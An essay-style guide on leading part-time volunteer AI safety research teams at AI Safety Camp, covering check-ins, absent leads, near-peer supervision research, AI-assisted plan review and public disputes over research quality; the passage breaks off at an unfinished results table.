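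Each member also needs time alone with the lead, about half an hour a week on a small team. The research manager who wrote the eight principles asks about the person first, then the project, then any obstacles. The lead should also ask volunteers how many hours they will really have next week and what they think is wrong with the project. A newcomer may be reluctant to criticise the lead's idea in front of the group. The same research manager considers prompt, open reports of negative results one of the best signs that people feel safe to fail.

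Leads can check in too often. The research manager heard of a technical manager who wanted a message from each team member every morning and evening, plus a slideshow for the weekly one-to-one. The team was unhappy with this. If each message took ten minutes, a volunteer who worked ten hours a week over five days would spend a sixth of that time on the messages alone.

At the end of week 5, the team uses the rule it wrote down in advance to decide whether to continue, narrow the question, change it or stop. The lead makes the final choice but should hear from everyone first. A team of four that saves weeks 12 to 14 for writing has 240 hours left for research at the end of week 5, 160 at the end of week 7 and 80 at the end of week 9. After about week 7, the team can still drop part of the project, but it rarely has time to start on a different question.

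Narrowing the question can work well even earlier. In the 10th edition, a team of four wanted to work on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Such research needs a lot of experimental infrastructure, so the team began with the smaller question of whether simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity could detect when it was being deceptive. The team started in early January and submitted a paper to a workshop in mid-February, so it would still have had a paper if the further experiments it ran over the next two months had failed.

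Writing often takes longer than planned, so the team should draft the methods and first results by about week 6. In 2023, Linda Linsefors led an AI Safety Camp team that reviewed research on how the brain represents human values. When the camp ended, the team still had literature to read. It planned to publish a shorter piece in July, which came out on 30 August, and expected to finish its main report within a few months. The main report isn't among the LessWrong posts listed under AI Safety Camp, though the team may have published it elsewhere.

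By week 12, the lead should ask who wants to continue after the camp. The 2023 team on regulating high-risk AI planned a second phase to run until the end of that year and invited new contributors. Its work grew into an organisation, AI Standards Lab. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists four later grants to the project, totalling $594,000.

If others will take over the project, the lead has to find them before the last week. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, the former head of Oxford's group recommends planning for succession early and acting on the plan. A student group needs a new head every year or so, but most camp projects need only someone who can run the code and answer questions about it.

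A team that stops should still publish what it learned. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) wrote up the abandoned projects that others could still learn from, even if the results were mostly negative. BorisTheBrave was on sabbatical and working independently, and so could drop a project without persuading teammates. A camp team can write a similar account in a page or two, covering what it tried, what happened and what it would try next. One 2025 team got stuck while training a tool for analysing language models, so it published a specific first experiment that someone else could run.

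### Three teams that changed course

Teams in the 8th and 10th editions summarised their own projects. Three of these summaries describe a team that worked without its lead, found faults in its lead's idea or divided up partway through.

In 2023, the Cyborgism team looked for ways to use language models to improve human thinking. Nicholas Kees Dupuis led 11 members, with help from four outside collaborators. Dupuis fell ill at the start and later often had to put other commitments first, but the team still worked on six subprojects. Robert Gambee led work on an app that simulated the comments a forum post might receive, and Henri Lemoine led work on a plugin that asked writers questions to stimulate their thinking. Individual members were responsible for three others, and a subteam wrote an essay for a contest. One outside collaborator, who had a lot of experience writing prompts, gave advice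 throughout.

The case shows that volunteers can produce a good deal while their lead is often unavailable, at least when the work divides easily and someone else can give expert advice. It doesn't show that they did as well as they would have with a healthy lead. The summary doesn't include how long Dupuis was away, who chose the six subprojects, or whether the team had planned them before the illness. Having six subprojects could mean that members took initiative, or that nobody was there to choose the best two. The organisers wanted every team that year to have a coordinator, but the Cyborgism team didn't name one in its member list. The summary's praise for members who "went above and beyond" is weak evidence, because GPT-4 wrote most of the text.

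Also in 2023, the DebateGPT team studied an idea that its lead, Paul Bricman, had tried just before the camp. He had rewarded a language model for winning debates against itself, hoping to make it more rational. Bricman and three teammates then asked whether winning debates is a good stand-in for seeking the truth, and whether a program can fairly decide who won. They tested models on their own benchmarks and read earlier work in philosophy. They reported "fundamental issues" with the original proposal and ways to improve it.

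Finding faults may have been a success, since the project was called an "Interdisciplinary Investigation of DebateGPT" and looking for them was part of the plan. The summary leaves out what the faults were, when the team found them, and how Bricman reacted. All four people, including Bricman and Bezou-Vrakatseli, put their names to the resulting document, *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, so the criticism evidently didn't break up the team.

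The document may have been hard for other researchers to use. Bricman and colleagues call it "largely a chimera", with the subject matter of an academic paper and some of the freedom of a novel. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, asked for a version for engineers and couldn't find evidence that the method had made models better at arguing. A team that finds a serious fault in its plan should also publish a short, plain account of the fault to save other people time.

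In 2025, the six-person AI Safety Scientist team had two broad aims: to learn about automating research and to try automating some AI safety research. It began by studying AI Scientist, an early system from Sakana AI for automating machine-learning research. In the later weeks it split into three subteams. One worked on automating tests of AI models, one on AI control, and one on a template that would let AI Scientist run experiments on steering a model's behaviour.

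Splitting up gave each group a narrower task, with about two people on each if they divided equally. The team's short summary doesn't include the reason for the split, its date or each group's results. Members may have disagreed, or the lead may have intended from the start to let people specialise once they understood the system. The lead, Lovkush Agarwal, was not a typical beginner. According to the MATS staff profile *Lovkush Agarwal*, the lead has a PhD in mathematics and spent about three years as a lecturer and four as a data scientist before taking part in the camp.

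Only the Cyborgism team clearly had a problem. The other two may have been doing ordinary research, where people often find faults and divide the work as they learn more. A lead who treats every change as a failure may stick with a bad plan, so asking whether the team still knows what it will finish by April is more useful.

### Why there are so few accounts of bad teams

Few leads or members from the 8th to 11th editions of AI Safety Camp have published accounts of how their teams worked from week to week. LessWrong's page for the camp lists more than 80 posts up to November 2025, nearly all of them research, announcements or appeals for money. Only one has "retrospective" in its title, and it is about a project from the 5th edition.

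A member of the 2023 team on soft optimisation (limiting how hard an AI system pursues its goal) found the work hard to do part-time but thought the team's beginners had learned a lot. Ariel Gil, who was on the 2023 regulation team and later worked at AI Standards Lab, thought the camp was a good place to start valuable projects with volunteers "even if some projects will fail". Gil didn't describe a failed project, and no detailed account by an unhappy participant from these editions appears to be public.

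This probably makes the teams look better run than they were. Members who quit in week 4 are unlikely to help write the final summary, and those who stay may want to impress future employers or funders. Whole projects can also be missing from the results. In the 8th edition, all 14 teams presented their findings at the end. The 10th edition opened 32 projects to applicants, but the organisers' list of results covers only 27. The other five may have failed to recruit a team, stopped early or never sent in a summary.

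Holton and Yagudin (2024) surveyed participants for *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, which the camp's organisers commissioned. Very few of the 24 respondents reported bad experiences, and those who did were frustrated with how their project had gone or how their team was organised. Lead-run teams could easily have the same problems, but most editions before 2024 did not use project leads. More than 90% of the 249 participants did not answer the survey, and Holton and Yagudin warn that people with very good or very bad experiences may be more likely to respond.

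*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* gives a franker account from outside the camp. It describes a programme of up to five weeks on the hardest parts of AI alignment that started two weeks late and was badly organised. Only about 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and expected colleagues who were more technical to write it, but the task turned out to need more than technical knowledge. A camp lead deals with far fewer people, but can make the same mistake by promising every member detailed comments and then giving the job to someone who can't do it.

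### Warning signs and repairs

The first four rows of the table come from cases at the camp. The last two are based on the experience of managers elsewhere and on how volunteer work differs from a job. Each sign can have other causes, so the lead should ask before acting.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Repair | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead misses two meetings or stops answering messages | Illness or other commitments | Appoint an acting lead and put one person in charge of each piece of work | Cyborgism |
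| The team keeps debating what the question means | The proposal depends on an unclear or false idea | Write down the fault, test one small example, and publish the criticism if the idea fails | DebateGPT |
| Members are working towards different goals | The aim is too broad | Split into subteams, each with its own output, and keep one joint meeting | AI Safety Scientist |
| A task is "nearly done" for two weeks | The task is too big or needs a skill the team lacks | Cut it down, ask an outsider, or publish the next step for others | The 2025 team stuck on training a tool |
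| A member goes quiet | Exams, paid work, confusion or loss of interest | Ask privately, then give them a smaller task or reassign the work | – |
| Everyone is waiting for the lead | The lead makes every decision | Let members decide anything that is easy to reverse | – |

Splitting a team has drawbacks because each subteam needs someone who can direct it, and a subteam of two loses half its members if one quits. In the 10th edition, a ten-person team studying how language models represent concepts had one subteam in the US and one in Europe, which makes meetings easier to schedule. The US members mostly worked on individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. This arrangement is reasonable for people who can work alone, but a beginner may get little help between meetings.

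Once a project had more than about ten people, the Anthropic manager could no longer track everything personally and had others manage parts of it. The Cyborgism team had 12 people including its lead, so it would probably have needed several people in charge even if Dupuis had stayed well.

### When the lead is absent

If a lead disappears, a team member should first ask when the lead expects to be back and what the team may decide in the meantime. The message should give a date, such as the next meeting, after which the team will go ahead. This makes it easy for a lead who is ill to hand over, and keeps the team from waiting for weeks out of politeness.

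The members should hold the next meeting at the usual time even if the lead doesn't come. They can choose an acting lead for two weeks, which is easier to agree to than taking over the project until April. Someone who answers messages and can get the others to make a decision is enough, even if they aren't the best researcher.

The team should then switch to the minimum version of the project in its plan. Members also need access to the data, the code and any accounts for paid computing. If only the lead has the passwords, the team may have to start again, so everyone should ask for access in week 1.

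Members who lack the knowledge to choose a direction should look for an outside adviser, like the one the Cyborgism team had. An adviser is more likely to agree to read one page and comment on one decision than to mentor the team. If the lead later returns, the acting lead should explain what the team decided and why. The team should credit the lead for the original idea whether or not the lead returns.

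Members can also leave. Quitting at the end of week 3 frees 110 of the 140 hours a member signed up for. If the lead hasn't replied and nobody else wants to act as lead, leaving is sensible, and the members should tell the organisers that the project has stopped.

### How much the organisers can help

When the camp was short of money, members could not count on the organisers to rescue a team. The 10th edition's budget did not cover continuous support for teams, or time to evaluate the camp or improve later editions. The organisers therefore had no paid time to check on every team, look for a replacement lead or find out afterwards why a project had failed.

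Holding a half-hour call with each of the 27 teams listed for the 10th edition would have taken 13.5 hours a week, or nearly seven for each of the two organisers. In a discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, an organiser wrote that they spent more than half their time on general communication and logistics. The third organiser they hoped to pay would have helped mainly with proposals and events rather than with struggling teams.

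The organisers could find teams in trouble with much less work by messaging every participant every two weeks to ask whether their team has met since the last message and whether they know what to do next. They would then call only the teams where someone answered no. The questions should go to members as well as leads, because a lead who has stopped working on the project may not reply.

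## What a team loses and keeps without a senior supervisor

A team that can't rely on the organisers depends on its lead for whatever a senior supervisor would have provided. But supervision involves several jobs, and a junior lead can do some of them about as well as a professor.

### The jobs a supervisor does

Daily technical help is the easiest kind of supervision to replace. A team member whose code fails needs someone who knows the software and will reply within a few days. A PhD student who used it last month may be more useful than a professor who hasn't written code in ten years. Many academic groups already work this way. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom*, 26 of 32 students reported that they got the technical knowledge for their experiments mainly from more senior students or postdocs.

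A junior lead can also encourage people, and probably remembers what it was like to be new. But a volunteer learns less from their praise than from a senior researcher's, because someone who has worked with three beginners can't judge with much confidence whether a fourth could make a career of research.

Junior leads can do some checking of methods, such as reading a teammate's code, repeating an analysis or asking why a graph looks odd. Finding a fault in an experiment they designed themselves is harder, and there is no senior supervisor to look for it.

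A supervisor may also discourage shortcuts, but the evidence for this is weak. *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* reports two randomised trials in which about 300 PhD students read written dilemmas and chose what they would do. When the supervisor in the story did not object to a poor research practice, 40% of students chose it, compared with 29% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these figures is 0.94 to 2.05, so the difference could be due to chance. Reading about a postdoc's experience made no detectable difference.

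Knowing prior work is harder still for someone new. A lead can search for published papers, but not for other groups' unpublished failures or forthcoming papers. The 2025 team that tested whether simple classifiers could detect deception in language models got results consistent with a paper that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, was producing at the same time. Replication is useful, but someone with friends at Apollo might have steered the volunteers towards a question nobody else was working on.

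Choosing a worthwhile question probably depends most on experience, because people learn which questions lead somewhere by watching many projects succeed and fail. The few people who have compared questions chosen by leads with questions chosen by established mentors have reported conflicting impressions. A participant in the 2022 AI Safety Camp, when mentors proposed the projects, looked briefly at the 9th edition's list and was surprised to find the projects no worse on average. A grantmaker who assessed an earlier round, apparently the 8th edition, thought the leads were much weaker than in past years.

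Senior supervisors introduce people to employers, collaborators and funders. A junior lead has few contacts to share, and their recommendation is likely to carry less weight with employers.

### Is leading easier than mentoring?

During the 9th edition, Linda Linsefors raised the worry that the format meant "inexperienced mentors leading inexperienced participants". She replied that a project lead's main job is to run a project from a written plan, which she considered much easier than mentoring, though leads are welcome to mentor their team members too. She also thought that leads largely made up for having less experience than those in other programmes by taking an active part in the work.

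The first step of her argument is right about the lead's workload. A mentor has to understand whatever question a trainee brings, work out what that trainee is bad at, and advise on choices such as whether to start a PhD. A lead needs to understand only one project, which they chose. More people can do this narrower job, but partly because it leaves some of a mentor's work undone. Newcomers still need the advice a mentor would have given, and if the lead isn't expected to provide it, they may get it from nobody.

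Leading also has difficulties that mentoring lacks. When a mentor's trainee loses interest, the problem is limited to that trainee, but when a lead's programmer loses interest, the project has no programmer and three other volunteers are left waiting for the code.

In the early weeks, a lead can follow the steps of a written plan that the organisers have already criticised and improved. The plan helps less if the first results rule it out, because the lead then has to choose a new question within days, probably without the organisers' help. That choice takes the kind of judgement the plan was meant to make less necessary.

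Taking part in the work plausibly makes up for a lead's inexperience when the mistakes are in carrying it out. A lead who runs the code every week will notice that half the data is missing long before a professor who reads a monthly summary. But a hands-on lead is less likely to catch a mistake in the design, because someone can spend ten hours a week on an experiment without noticing that it can't answer the question. Working closely on it may even make the fault harder to see.

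The argument also depends on the size of the team. By the earlier estimate, the lead of a five-person team has about four hours a week for research and the lead of an eight-person team has one. The lead of a large team may therefore have neither a senior researcher's experience nor much contact with the work.

Linsefors added that leads had been very happy with the arrangement because they got extra help on their projects. This explains why people keep applying to lead, but it is weak evidence of how well they guide their volunteers.

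### What participants said about their mentors

Camp teams managed without much senior supervision before they had project leads. In early 2022, Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a PhD in physics, interviewed some participants and mentors from earlier editions, when teams came up with their own projects. Steiner expected to hear that mentors mattered and was surprised by how little participants valued them.

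Steiner called the mentoring "Not pointless, but not crucial." Most of the mentors gave little time, which Steiner thought understandable. The teams made their own project decisions, while the mentors gave occasional advice and helped by proofreading the final reports.

Steiner made an exception for mentors who put in a lot of time, so the finding is mainly about mentors who were seldom there and doesn't show that teams can do without senior people. Interviews about absent mentors can't show what present ones would have added. Participants know whether their mentor turned up, but not which mistakes the mentor would have caught. For example, a team that never learns its experiment lacked a control will sincerely report that it managed fine.

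Steiner's interviewees were also more experienced than many of today's volunteers. They had typically spent one to three years thinking about AI alignment and had good machine-learning or other skills. Steiner compared them to people early in graduate school. They resemble junior project leads more than people who joined a team after an introductory course. This suggests that today's leads could cope with little supervision, but it doesn't show that the newest members of their teams could.

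Some teams may also have chosen their questions badly. By the time Steiner published, the organisers had switched to projects proposed by mentors, and Steiner suspected this was because some teams had picked poor projects and run into difficulties. If so, the interviewees may have missed their mentors least when choosing a project, which is where a mentor would have helped them most.

Steiner pointed out that closer supervision could improve the research but make it a weaker signal of the participants' abilities, particularly in conceptual work. An employer who reads a good paper by four beginners and a famous professor may be unsure whether the beginners came up with the ideas.

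The interviews support the modest claim that a team loses little by giving up a mentor who would have appeared only twice. A lead who gives ten hours a week may well help more with the team's everyday work.

### Research on near-peer supervision

Near-peer supervision, in which the supervisor is only a few years ahead of the person supervised, is common in university laboratories, and researchers have studied it there. Feldon, Litson and colleagues, in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development* (2019), provide the most encouraging evidence for junior leads. They recruited 336 students starting biology PhDs at 53 American universities and followed them for four years. Each year the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited. Two raters independently scored it on 12 skills, such as forming a testable hypothesis, using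 proper controls and recognising the study's limits.

In the second year, the students also reported who in their laboratory took part in activities such as discussing research and designing experiments. The researchers then looked for reports that predicted which students would improve, and expressed the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

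Students whose postdocs joined in laboratory discussions had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily over the four years. A student who otherwise had a 25% chance of steady improvement would then have a 58% chance. Simply having postdocs in the laboratory did not predict improvement. Between the third and fourth years, the odds ratio for moving to a higher-scoring group or staying in the highest one was 5.14 when postdocs joined the discussions and 4.50 when senior PhD students did. No measure of faculty activity or mentoring predicted improvement.

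These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the figure of 4.2 runs from 1.59 to 11.10, which in the one-in-four example means a chance between 35% and 79%. Only about 21 of the 297 students in the analysis (7%) made a positive move between the third and fourth years, so the two larger odds ratios are based on very few people. The researchers tested 78 possible predictors, though they adjusted for the number of tests. Between 31% and 57% of the skill scores were missing, depending on the year.

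The faculty result also means less than it seems to. The mentoring questions covered the faculty of the whole PhD programme, not the student's own supervisor. Students only ticked which activities their supervisor took part in, which doesn't distinguish a supervisor who speaks once a month from one who is there every day. Every student in a permanent laboratory also had a supervisor. Feldon and colleagues therefore show that active near-peers may add a lot to a laboratory that a senior scientist already runs, but they did not study what happens without one.

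Studies of undergraduates come a little closer to that question. Undergraduates in American laboratories often work under a "postgraduate", meaning a PhD student or postdoc, who reports to a faculty member. Some also deal with the faculty member directly. Aikens, Sadselia and colleagues (2016) found that postgraduates could mentor effectively by themselves, but that undergraduates who also had direct contact with faculty reported better outcomes. Undergraduates reported the largest gains in thinking and working like a scientist when all three people dealt with one another.

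Joshi, Aikens and Dolan (2019) found a similar pattern in a survey of more than 1,000 undergraduates in the life sciences. Those without direct faculty contact reported less confidence in their research abilities, a weaker sense of being a scientist, and less output such as talks and papers, but their career intentions did not differ. Those with direct contact reported about the same confidence, identity and output whether or not they also worked with a postgraduate, though those who worked with both reported greater gains in scientific thinking.

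Contact with faculty may not have caused these differences. *Race and Gender Differences in Undergraduate Research Mentoring Structures and Research Outcomes* (2017) compared 443 students who had direct contact with faculty to 237 who didn't, but nobody assigned the students to either group. Faculty may spend more time with students who are already doing well, and the researchers warn that something else, such as earlier research experience, could explain both the contact and the better outcomes. The students also reported their own outcomes, whereas raters scored the PhD students' writing in the study by Feldon's group.

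Introductions are easier to study over a long period. In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) analysed the publications of 22,601 researchers in four sciences. They counted the most-cited 5% in a field each year as top scientists, and checked who had written a paper with one in the first three years of their career. Among researchers whose early record was not outstanding in any respect, 27.2% of those with a top coauthor were top scientists themselves 20 years into their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without.

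Part of this gap reflects differences that existed from the start. When Li and colleagues controlled for early output, citations and institutional prestige, a top coauthor raised the odds by only 14% to 19%, depending on the field. That would lift a 15.7% chance to about 18%. They also compared 4,875 pairs of researchers with similar, modest early records, in which only one of the two had a top coauthor. The researchers with one went on to average 14% to 24% more citations per paper and to work with between a third and two-thirds more new top scientists, as one would expect if the first contact led to others.

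They could not rule out that top scientists attract the best students, and they studied only people whose careers lasted at least 20 years. Early coauthorship with a well-known scientist isn't essential. According to *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, only 27% of the prominent researchers in eight fields had written a paper with another prominent researcher in the first five years of their careers.

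### From laboratories to remote volunteers

Even an undergraduate who never speaks to the professor works under a postgraduate whom the professor supervises, on a project the professor pays for. If the experiment makes no sense, the professor may notice when the postgraduate describes it. A camp team with a junior lead has nobody in the professor's position. The laboratory studies therefore compare more senior contact with less, and probably understate what a team loses when it has none.

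They may also overstate what a junior lead can offer. A postdoc has finished a PhD and may have spent six or more years in research, while a lead can qualify with one year of a PhD or one training programme. The senior PhD students in the study by Feldon's group are a closer match to these leads than the postdocs are.

*Virtually the Same?* reports on 227 undergraduates in 22 research programmes that moved online in summer 2020 because of the pandemic. Their confidence in their research skills rose by an estimated 0.87 points on a scale from 1 to 6. On average they didn't feel more like scientists or become more interested in research careers, although those who started with low scores on these measures did gain. Some of those students' gain may not be real, because people who score unusually low on one survey tend to score closer to average on the next, whatever happens in between.

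The researchers had no in-person comparison group, but the gain in confidence resembled gains in earlier studies of in-person programmes, which is mildly good news for online teams. Still, the students had research mentors at established institutions and worked for about nine weeks. At the 35 to 40 hours a week that the researchers give for a typical summer placement, that is more than 300 hours, while a camp volunteer signs up for 140.

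The finding most likely to carry over to volunteer AI safety teams is that near-peers help when they take part in discussions, since this doesn't depend on laboratory equipment and a lead can act on it in every weekly meeting. The advantages of contact with senior people probably carry over too, but a lead has to look outside the team for that contact.

### A team led by an established researcher

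In the 10th edition of the same programme, one team had a senior lead, Abram Demski. The four other members heard his talks, met him one-to-one each week, and helped him revise a paper, coauthored by two of them, that sets out his research approach. After the programme, two members kept meeting him regularly.

Demski gave the members what a junior lead finds hardest to provide. He had chosen the question after years of work on related problems, he knew the earlier research because some of it was his own, and a volunteer who writes a paper with him can mention his name to an employer. If each one-to-one lasted half an hour and each talk an hour, he spent three hours a week on the team, or about 42 hours over 14 weeks, not counting preparation. That is far more than the mentors in Steiner's interviews seem to have given, so we also can't tell from this team how much of the benefit came from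 Demski's seniority and how much from his time.

The volunteers spent the three months on Demski's agenda. If it turns out to be mistaken, the talks and coauthorship will have helped their careers more than they helped AI safety. A junior lead's project is more likely to be small enough for its members to change its direction.

Demski's team also recorded the talks and planned to put them online. A junior lead working in the same area could have the team watch one before the first meeting, which would teach them some of what Demski knows about earlier work without taking more of his time. They would still need someone to tell them whether their own idea makes sense.

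### How to borrow senior judgement

A lead can get some of this from two short reviews. The first should come in December or early January, after the team has formed but before it starts work. A good person to ask is the first author of the most recent paper the plan builds on. This is often a PhD student or postdoc who remembers what went wrong in the experiments and gets fewer requests than the professor listed last.

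The lead should send the reviewer one page and ask two or three questions that the team can't answer for itself, such as whether anyone has tried this and given up without publishing, what would most likely make the result meaningless, and which part the reviewer would drop. Asking "Could you give us feedback?" is worse because it leaves the reviewer to work out what the team needs to know.

In the invented project on small models that back down, an experienced reviewer would quickly notice if the plan lacked the neutral question "Are you sure?" The team could add it in a few minutes in January, but if they learned in week 13 that it was missing, they would have to collect new answers while finishing the paper.

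For the same reason, the second review should cover the draft of the methods and first results that the team writes by about week 6. Steiner's interviewees found mentors useful as proofreaders of the final report, but by then a reviewer can improve little beyond the wording and the claims. If the reviewer is willing to give another half-hour, the lead should use it at the end of week 5, when the team decides whether to change course.

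A reviewer who spends an hour on the plan and two on the draft gives the team three hours, compared with roughly 42 in an arrangement like Demski's. That isn't enough time to get to know the volunteers. But a reviewer who has read the draft can recommend it to a colleague, which partly makes up for the introductions a junior lead can't make.

Some projects can give a senior person a formal role instead. One 2025 team, which studied whether anyone could keep advanced AI under control, listed Remmelt Ellen as project lead, Forrest Landry as supervisor and Anders Sandberg, an established researcher on long-term risks, as head of research. Ellen already ran the camp, so would have found it easier than most leads to recruit them.

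Leads with few contacts will struggle to find even one reviewer. Access to senior scientists is uneven in universities too. In the 2017 comparison of undergraduates, the odds of having direct contact with a faculty member were about 1.7 times as high for men as for women. The organisers could make access fairer by asking a few researchers each autumn to promise two reviews, then assigning those reviews to leads who have no contacts.

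### What AI review can add

AI models can also review a plan at any hour for very little money. As of late 2026, they are good enough at research tasks to be worth using, but they are still poor substitutes for an experienced supervisor.

The best recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The tasks include planning research projects, which is close to what a lead needs. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee on any task.

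Matching an employee of a research group is a high standard, and many junior leads would fail it too. A lead who can't find a human reviewer has to choose between an AI review and none. A model that does most of what an expert would do in planning a project can probably spot a missing control, a sample that is too small or a relevant paper the lead hasn't read. That is an inference, because Epoch AI tested how well models do the work themselves, and criticising someone else's plan may be easier or harder.

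The models are weak where a junior lead most needs help. Hong found that on the research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A lead who asks a model for a research question may therefore get one that someone has already answered. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a lead who has written a plan with a model's help should not ask the same model whether the plan is better than a teammate's.

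It makes more sense for the lead to ask a model for the five most serious problems with the plan than to ask whether the plan is good. A team member can then check each problem against the sources or the code. Several may be wrong or trivial, but checking them takes perhaps an hour and teaches the member something about the project.

A lead can also test an AI reviewer before relying on it, by removing something important from a plan they trust, such as the neutral question in the invented project, and checking whether the model flags the omission. If it doesn't, the lead has reason not to take its approval of the real plan very seriously. The AI review should come before the human one, so that a senior researcher with only an hour to give doesn't spend half of it on faults the model could have found.

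## Judging the quality of the research

In January 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp asked the public for money to keep the programme going, and several people responded with opinions about its research. The 9th edition, the second with project leads, had just begun. The exchange is still the most detailed public argument about whether leads produce good work, although none of the outsiders claimed to have read everything a lead-run edition produced.

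### The dispute of early 2024

Oliver Habryka assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. He described the assessment in a comment that another reader copied into the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He recalled judging mostly the leads and their teams, and thought this was for the 2023 edition. Almost none of the leads or research directions excited him, and he found the leads markedly worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but they were such a small fraction that he recommended against a grant.

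Habryka's view was a forecast, because he judged people and plans before the work started. Some of the drop he saw probably came from the change in format. Established researchers proposed the projects in 2022, and people who answer an open call usually look weaker beside them. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because he also preferred the camps up to 2021, when participants came up with the projects themselves.

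Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, found only two papers from 2022 or later among those the organisers had listed for donors. One was in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He thought this was a poor rate for a programme whose latest edition had 52 participants by his count. He also doubted that Remmelt Ellen could tell good research from bad, because Ellen had promoted writing on the limits of AI control that Kwa considered very probably unsound. Linda Linsefors replied that most of the projects were in her stream rather than Ellen's.

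Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) at Apollo Research, disagreed with Kwa. He had taken part in the 2022 edition and, after a brief look at the 2024 projects, was surprised that he thought they were no worse on average than those mentors had proposed for 2022. He was not neutral, since he credited the camp with much of his career and had just given it €5,000.

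Bushnaq and Habryka may both be right. Bushnaq said he had paid little attention to the 2023 edition, the one Habryka assessed. Habryka was also judging which projects deserved a grant, while Bushnaq was comparing the average quality of one edition with that of another. If most projects in both editions were mediocre and a few were good, Bushnaq would see no decline and Habryka would still find little to fund.

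Two other former participants took positions in between. Marius Hobbhahn thought the camp's projects were of lower quality than those at MATS, but found this natural because the people were more junior. Linsefors said this seemed correct. Peter Barnett thought all the projects in Linsefors's stream were good or fine, but worried about Ellen's, where three of the four seemed to be about communication, politics or advocacy. He would have preferred a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data, rather than an attempt to organise the two groups. Ellen answered that each project had a carefully limited scope, and that one of the three would assess possible campaigns but not run any.

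### What a count of papers can show

Kwa's count is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. As Bushnaq pointed out, the organisers had listed only eight papers. Six dated from 2018 to 2021, or 1.5 a year, so at that rate we would expect three in 2022 and 2023 combined. If papers appear at random times, there is a 42% chance of seeing two or fewer in those two years even if the rate had not changed.

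The count is also almost irrelevant to project leads, because both of the recent papers came from teams in editions before 2023, when the lead format began. The organisers' list was incomplete too. It left out a 2022 paper on AI systems that learn the wrong goal, which a team from the 5th edition presented at ICML, another top conference. It also left out a paper on how language-model-like networks solve mazes, which an 8th-edition team posted in December 2023, the month before Kwa wrote.

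Kwa thought the 2022 and 2023 teams had had enough time to publish, but the 8th edition had ended less than a year before his count. One paper begun at the first camp, in 2018, did not reach NeurIPS until 2021.

Kwa and Ellen disagreed about the value of peer review. Kwa saw it as a basic check that work is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard, and he thought interpretability had matured enough for this check to apply. Ellen answered that the camp doesn't push teams towards selective journals and conferences, and that most of the groundbreaking research in AI safety first appeared elsewhere. Even if Ellen is right, plenty of poor research also appeared outside those venues, so readers still need some way to tell good work from bad. Acceptance at a machine-learning conference would also be the wrong test for a policy project.

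Ellen suggested a fairer test, comparing editions. He would be concerned if later ones produced relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs than earlier ones. No one appears to have published this comparison for the editions with project leads.

At least one project has since been a clear success of the kind Kwa was looking for. Domenic Rosati's team in the 9th edition worked on making language models resist harmful fine-tuning, extra training that removes a model's safeguards. One of the resulting papers appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. It shows that a camp project can reach a top conference, but its ten authors include several professors, so it doesn't show that a junior lead can get there without senior help.

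### The soft-optimisation post

Ellen had invited people to read the camp's posts and judge the thinking in them. Kwa lacked the time and expertise to judge most of them, but he could judge the one by the 8th edition's soft-optimisation team because it cited his own work.

Kwa thought the team's post was a bit below one of his own in quality and volume, and he didn't consider his own quite good enough to publish formally. His post had taken nine person-weeks. He estimated that the team's had taken 24, assuming that four people had worked half-time for 12 weeks, and added that Jeremy Gillen had also spent some time on it.

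A member of the team thought an estimate of 24 full-time weeks was far too high and guessed 12 to 15. This member had worked about ten hours a week. If all four members did the same for 12 weeks, the team worked 480 hours, or 12 weeks of 40 hours, which matches the lower end of the guess. The member added that the team were beginners and had spent much of the time learning about the topic.

The verdict depends a good deal on which figure is used. By Kwa's, the team needed 2.7 times as much work as he did to write something slightly weaker; by the member's, it needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. If, for illustration, half of the time in the member's figure went on learning, the research itself took six to seven and a half weeks, which is less than Kwa's nine.

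Whether to subtract the hours spent learning depends on what the project was for. If it was for research, all the hours count, because the team had to learn the subject before it could write the post. Kwa didn't start as an expert either. He had no training in probability or statistics when he wrote his post, though he thought he had been lucky to find a topic that didn't require it. As research, the project seems to have produced a modest result for a fairly large amount of volunteers' time.

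For someone who wants training, the skills the four members gained matter more than the post. The test is whether they could design a study they couldn't have designed before, and whether they would have learned as much from a course or from 120 hours of working alone. The member thought they had learned a lot, but nobody in the discussion offered any other evidence.

Linsefors argued that papers are a poor measure of the camp because most of its value comes from the skills people gain. Kwa added a link to her reply in his original comment. She may be right, but the camp then needs separate evidence that people gain those skills, which weak research does not provide. Every project also needs a theory of change, and for most research projects it depends on the findings, so it is fair to judge those projects as research too.

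### What the 10th edition produced

AI Safety Camp (2025) published a list of results from 27 projects in its 10th edition on 5 September 2025, more than four months after the projects ended. The table below counts each project once, under the most substantial result that the organisers listed or the team described.

| Most substantial result | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
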